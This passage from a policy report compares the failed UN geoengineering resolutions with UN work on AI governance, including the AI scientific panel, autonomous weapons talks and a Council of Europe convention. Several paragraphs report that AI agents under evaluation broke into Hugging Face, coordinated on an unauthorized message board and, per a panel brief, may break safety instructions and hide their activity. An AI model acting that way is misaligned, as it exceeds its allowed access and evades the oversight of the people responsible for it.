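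The chairs of the negotiating group drafted the last and even narrower version of the Swiss proposal, under which UNEP would only have prepared a paper on options for a repository, a public collection of information about SRM. The African Group had itself proposed a repository, but McLaren and Corry report that the group could not accept a role for WMO, or wording that seemed to legitimize new SRM "activities". The United States did not want to gather submissions from governments and campaigners before neutral scientific information was available. It also found the opening paragraphs on precaution too strong, while the African Group, Mexico, Pakistan and Pacific island states found them too weak. UNEP's *Proposed clustering of draft resolutions and decisions* (2024) records the withdrawal on 29 February.

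*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that no government tabled a text on SRM at the next session, in December 2025. People discussed SRM only in corridors, briefings and side events. The session was tense. The American delegation formally dissociated itself, and for the first time governments failed to adopt the summary of UNEP's main scientific assessment. The next regular session is due in 2027.

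The most concrete suggestion since the second withdrawal has been to take the issue to another UN body. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift*, propose the General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority of the votes, or the UN's human rights bodies.

### Explanations for the failures

Many observers in 2019 suspected that fossil-fuel interests were behind the opposition, since the two leading opponents were major oil producers. The best evidence for this is an interview in McLaren and Corry's *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*. Asked about the risk that geoengineering would replace emissions cuts, a delegate from an opposing country answered, "That's what we want", and explained that carbon removal and capture would let the country keep using fossil fuels.

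This fits 2019 better than 2024. The 2024 draft left out carbon removal, the technology that delegate wanted to protect. By then the Biden administration had made emissions cuts a priority, yet it resisted a UN process much as the Trump administration had. McLaren and Corry, in *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed*, offer the broader explanation that great powers like to keep their freedom of action. One delegate told them that the United States believed it had a technological lead in SRM. In 2019, too, some delegates had told The Economist that the Americans did not want to discuss rules that might restrict their future options.

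Concessions on the choice of forum did not bring agreement, which suggests that forum was not the underlying problem. Switzerland named the IPCC as the primary forum in 2019 and still failed. In 2024 the chairs gave the WMO a role, as the Americans had wanted, and lost the African Group's support as a result. Forum mattered mainly because it would determine what counted as evidence and who had a say. The IPCC relies on published research, which on SRM comes largely from computer models made in rich countries. Delegates from several developing countries told McLaren and Corry that they felt better represented at UNEP.

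Some countries also feared that studying a technology makes it more acceptable. Zaman and colleagues report that some delegations thought a resolution might signal approval of SRM, and that many developing countries feared institutional work at UNEP could eventually lead to deployment. This fear best explains why the African Group asked for more information but rejected a process for collecting it. The group wanted to share existing knowledge without encouraging new experiments. The United States could not have shared this fear, since it was asking for more research.

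McLaren and Corry think disputes over forum, timing and definitions were symptoms of a deeper conflict. Besides observing the 2019 talks, they interviewed 29 people: eight government delegates, 15 members of civil society groups and six climate modellers. They identified three views of a future with geoengineering:

- In the "idealised" view, common among modellers and some delegates, experts can judge each technology by its effect on the climate, and some competent global authority will use it for the general good.
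- In the "situated" view, which most of the civil society interviewees and some delegates held, geoengineering belongs to a history of colonialism and fossil-fuel extraction, and powerful countries will impose it on weaker ones.
- In the "pragmatist" view, common among negotiators, the technologies may deserve study, but with precaution and with many countries and kinds of knowledge involved.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers found some of their civil society interviewees at a school in Nigeria run by a prominent opponent of geoengineering, so the interviews cannot show how common each view is. Interviewees also did not fit neatly into one view. Modellers whose simulations assume a single global controller often expected countries to act alone in reality, and some foresaw trade sanctions or military threats in response.

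In 2019 several experts, including Joshua Horton and Sikina Jinnah in the collection by Corry and colleagues, advised Switzerland to separate SRM from carbon removal. McLaren and Corry doubted that this would have saved the resolution. Switzerland followed the advice in 2024, and the talks still failed over many of the same questions. But Horton had expected carbon removal to be the easier subject, and nobody has tried a resolution on that alone.

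### A loss for oversight or support for non-use?

Janos Pasztor, a former UN official who had led an initiative on geoengineering governance, called the 2024 outcome "a missed opportunity" in *UNEA6 fails to adopt SRM resolution* (2024). McLaren and Corry agree that governments lost a chance to share information more widely, which mattered most to countries without their own research programmes. Companies such as Make Sunsets could carry on as before. UNEP had commissioned its own expert report on SRM after the 2019 failure, which made the loss smaller, but that report lacked a mandate from governments.

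Biermann and Gupta, who have argued for a non-use agreement, see the same events as a success. African diplomats had called for non-use in a UN negotiation and won support from Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. In their view, researchers will now find it harder to say that they are developing SRM to benefit poor countries. Campaigners responded similarly, and one called the African negotiating effort "a major victory" in a Geoengineering Monitor press release. After the 2019 withdrawal, by contrast, Gupta wrote that a UN assessment was urgently needed and blamed its defeat on countries that did not want a precautionary message.

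Support for non-use was substantial, as Biermann and Gupta say, but the assembly did not endorse it. China, India and Russia did not clearly take a side. Opinion may also be more varied than government positions suggest. Hassan and Thompson, whose organization promotes deliberation about SRM, met people in Nairobi in 2025 who wanted a ban and others who wanted stronger governance. Many opposed deployment but wanted to learn more. One civil society representative told them that not talking about SRM doesn't stop decisions about it from being made elsewhere.

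Both readings can be correct, because the talks revealed more opposition to SRM than many researchers had assumed but produced no new way to monitor anyone who develops it.

### The shipping comparison

A dispute over shipping helps separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the coalition. In October 2025, governments at the IMO were due to adopt a plan to charge ships for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with measures such as tariffs and port fees. Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the proposal passed by 57 votes to 49.

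The shipping plan dealt with a familiar problem, ships' emissions, and involved no speculative technology. The American and Saudi resistance in Nairobi can therefore be explained without reasons specific to geoengineering. The comparison is imperfect because the plan was binding and would have cost money, while Switzerland had asked for a study.

The opposing coalition is probably enough to explain the 2019 withdrawal. It was small, and Switzerland might well have won a vote, but a study that the United States rejected would have carried less weight. In 2024 two groups blocked the draft. The United States and Saudi Arabia would not accept a text that recognized non-use. The African Group, whose objection did concern the technology, would not accept one that could allow new research and experiments. A vote would have been much riskier for Switzerland that year, because the African Group's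 54 countries make up more than a quarter of the assembly.

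## United Nations work on AI compared with the geoengineering cases (2023–2026)

In August 2025, eighteen months after Switzerland withdrew its second draft resolution at UNEA, the UN General Assembly created a panel of independent experts on AI that reports to every government, which is roughly what Switzerland had wanted for geoengineering. Both assemblies have the same 193 member states, and their resolutions are not binding. But the General Assembly regularly votes on resolutions, so opposition from a few states does not usually force a sponsor to withdraw a text.

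### From the first resolutions to a scientific panel

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024 without a vote. The United States had drafted the text, which UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) linked to closing the digital gap between countries. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The United States supported it, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*. Both resolutions covered only civilian uses. The Assembly addressed military AI that December in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*.

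In September 2024, between the civilian and military texts, world leaders agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding statement on digital technology. In it they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern AI, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains. Negotiators spent several months of 2025 working out the details. The opening clause of the June draft (United Nations, 2025) did not promise the panel "balanced geographic representation", but the opening clause of the United Nations draft of 17 July did.

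The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), creates an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and issues one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel may not deal with military AI.

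The same resolution creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to negotiate a final text. Neither body received its own budget. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged governments and private donors to contribute. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

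### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly had left the choice of panel members to a later meeting. The Secretary-General issued an open call and recommended 40 names, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the list as a whole because the United States had asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

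The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian nominee who it said helped run a large state-owned bank. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that Switzerland, Israel, Canada and South Korea joined.

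The objection marked a change in the American position. Under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the first AI resolution and joined the consensus on the Compact. The Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, then opposed the appointments six months later. It still takes part in the discussions. A White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

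### What the panel and the Dialogue produced

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects in the report, including the state of the science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's main warning was that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicize the panel's work, as Tanner and colleagues report. In Tech Policy Press, however, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

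The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced a second publication much faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

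The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists areas of "emerging convergence" from that summary, including the promise of AI for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, both of which governments can acknowledge without giving up much.

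The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The American position will not make this easier. The Center's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at a Security Council meeting on advanced AI in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

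Agreement quickly broke down in late November over a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and development. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the Assembly's economic committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, and Switzerland also voted against. Much of the opposition concerned procedure. The EU thought Russia was trying to influence the review of UN digital policy before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak evidence of opposition to UN work on AI itself, but it shows that a majority can approve a text without persuading the countries where much of the technology is made.

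### Why the AI panel passed and the geoengineering study did not

Both proposals asked for experts to assess a technology for governments, and neither would have regulated anything. The United States opposed both at some stage. The results might have differed because the Assembly used majority voting, the panel had a narrow mandate and AI attracted wider interest.

The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, so voting explains less than it might seem to. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was alone in opposing it. The United States was plainly willing to stand alone that day but did not do so over AI. It may have seen little point in resisting a text that would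 have passed anyway. Voting mattered more in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. In UNEA's practice, an American objection would probably have been enough to stop the appointments. UNEA's rules also allow votes, so the difference is one of custom.

The narrow mandate is not enough to explain the outcome either. Switzerland's final text in 2019 asked only for a compilation of existing research, and its final text in 2024 asked for a paper on options for a public collection of information. Both failed, though they were narrower than the AI panel's mandate. Leaving out military AI probably did help, because that is where powerful states are least willing to accept scrutiny.

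The most likely explanation is that most governments wanted something from AI. In August 2025 the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, supported the resolution because it hoped for help building AI capacity and a say in the rules. At UNEA, many African governments wanted nothing from SRM and feared that a study would make it respectable. That fear hardly applied to AI, which companies were already selling around the world. Leaders had also promised the AI panel in the Compact a year earlier, while Switzerland had no such promise to rely on at UNEA.

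American decisions in early 2024 support this reading. Switzerland withdrew its SRM draft on 29 February, after the Biden administration resisted a new UN expert process. Three weeks later, the same administration won the General Assembly's unanimous consent for its AI resolution. This suggests that the administration had no general objection to discussing new technology at the UN, although the comparison is inexact because the AI resolution created no new body.

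Tony Oweke formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he compares the panel with the scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity. He argues that such bodies need both scientific independence and political support, and that those that lose the balance "lose authority and wither". The IPCC, the climate panel that the United States preferred to UNEP in 2019, secures political support by having governments approve its summaries line by line. Resolution 79/325 doesn't require this approval for the AI panel. The lack of this step probably helped the panel publish a brief within about three months of the Hugging Face incident, but it also makes the panel's publications easier for governments to disregard.

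### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so these talks resemble UNEA more closely than the General Assembly does.

In November 2026, after about 13 years of talks, governments agreed to develop new rules on killer robots within two years but left open whether the rules will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which disappointed human rights groups. Some negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function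 (*Killer robots*, 2026).

The talks have produced this kind of compromise before. In 2021, governments agreed only to keep talking, not to negotiate a treaty, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The 2026 outcome goes further because governments now have a deadline for developing rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) found that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules, even though the experts' report in September was "significantly watered down".

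The need for consensus ended the process at UNEA, while in Geneva it has kept the process going, but in a weak form. One probable reason is that the weapons talks already had a standing group, so governments that disagreed could settle for extending its work. Switzerland was trying to start a new process at UNEA, so failing to agree meant having none. The sides in Geneva could also postpone deciding the legal status of the rules, whereas negotiators at UNEA had to either include a reference to non-use in the text or leave it out.

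The General Assembly offers a limited way around the consensus rule. On 2 December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but it could order only informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Human Rights Watch has called for a separate treaty process modelled on earlier humanitarian disarmament agreements. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated their treaties without waiting for every military power, and the United States and Russia joined neither. A separate process could therefore produce an autonomous weapons treaty sooner, but probably without the countries whose weapons matter most.

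### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest AI counterpart to the 2013 amendment is a convention from outside the UN on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. As with the amendment, each state must still formally consent before the convention binds it.

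The convention has a much lower threshold for entry into force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. If the 2013 amendment had needed five acceptances instead of 37, Estonia's acceptance would have brought it into force in 2019.

A low threshold lets willing states start early but does not bring in reluctant ones, so the AI convention could take effect without binding either the United States or China. The amendment sets permit rules for one activity, while the convention more generally requires governments to ensure that AI respects certain principles. The convention does not cover national security, and it gives governments some choice in how they deal with private companies.

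| Forum | Request | Legal force | Decision rule | Main objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEA, 2019 and 2024 | Expert study of geoengineering, then of SRM alone | Not binding | Consensus in practice | United States, Saudi Arabia; African Group in 2024 | Withdrawn twice |
| General Assembly, 2025–26 | AI panel and annual Dialogue | Not binding | Majority vote if a state asks | United States, Paraguay (vote on members) | Both at work |
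| Conventional weapons talks, 2026 | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Consensus | Russia, United States, Israel | Two years to draft rules |
| London Protocol, 2013 | Permit rules for ocean fertilization | Binding on states that accept | Two-thirds of parties must accept | None blocked adoption | Nine of 37 acceptances |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Convention on AI and human rights | Binding on states that ratify | Five ratifications | None blocked adoption | Open for signature |

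### Where the comparison breaks down

Geoengineering negotiators were trying to govern something hardly anyone was doing. A ban on commercial ocean fertilization closed no existing business, and a non-use agreement on SRM would change nothing for nearly every country. AI is already in mass commercial use, so a comparable rule would mean withdrawing products or halting current work. The 2013 amendment stops a project when there is too little information to determine its likely effects. A government that applied the same test to the most advanced AI would have to stop a great deal of work, because the panel doubts that today's safeguards will work on more capable agents.

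Governments also have more to lose by limiting AI than by limiting geoengineering. No government gives up growth or military strength today by refusing to spread iron in the sea. The American delegate's reference to economic and strategic competition suggests that her government sees AI very differently. The leading states may therefore resist binding limits on AI harder than the geoengineering cases suggest. Getting governments to talk is probably easier, though, because so many want a share of AI's benefits. At the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

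AI development is highly concentrated. The panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Far more people and organizations can carry out small geoengineering projects. A village paid for the Haida Gwaii iron release, and the start-up Make Sunsets launched its own balloons. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover most of the computing behind advanced AI, but a UN majority without either country would cover little of it. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, made alongside the UN process. Both countries are also forming their own groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-backed AI organization, and 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American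 initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

Violations would be hard to detect in either field, for different reasons. The Haida Gwaii iron release stayed out of the newspapers for about three months, but the people on the ship knew what they were doing, whereas an AI developer may not know what its own system is doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and the panel warns that agents can hide their activity. Large data centres are easier to find than a fishing boat, but an inspector would still have to work out what the computers inside were being used for.

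AI differs most from the geoengineering cases in how fast the technology changes. The panel reported that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that continued through the two years that governments have given themselves to develop weapons rules, capacity would grow about 11- to 64-fold. Ocean fertilization has changed much less in the thirteen years since the parties adopted the amendment, and the definition they wrote then still fits. Drafters of an AI treaty could not count on their definitions lasting that long. The London Protocol's quick procedure for changing annexes comes closest to keeping pace, but the parties cannot yet use it for marine geoengineering.
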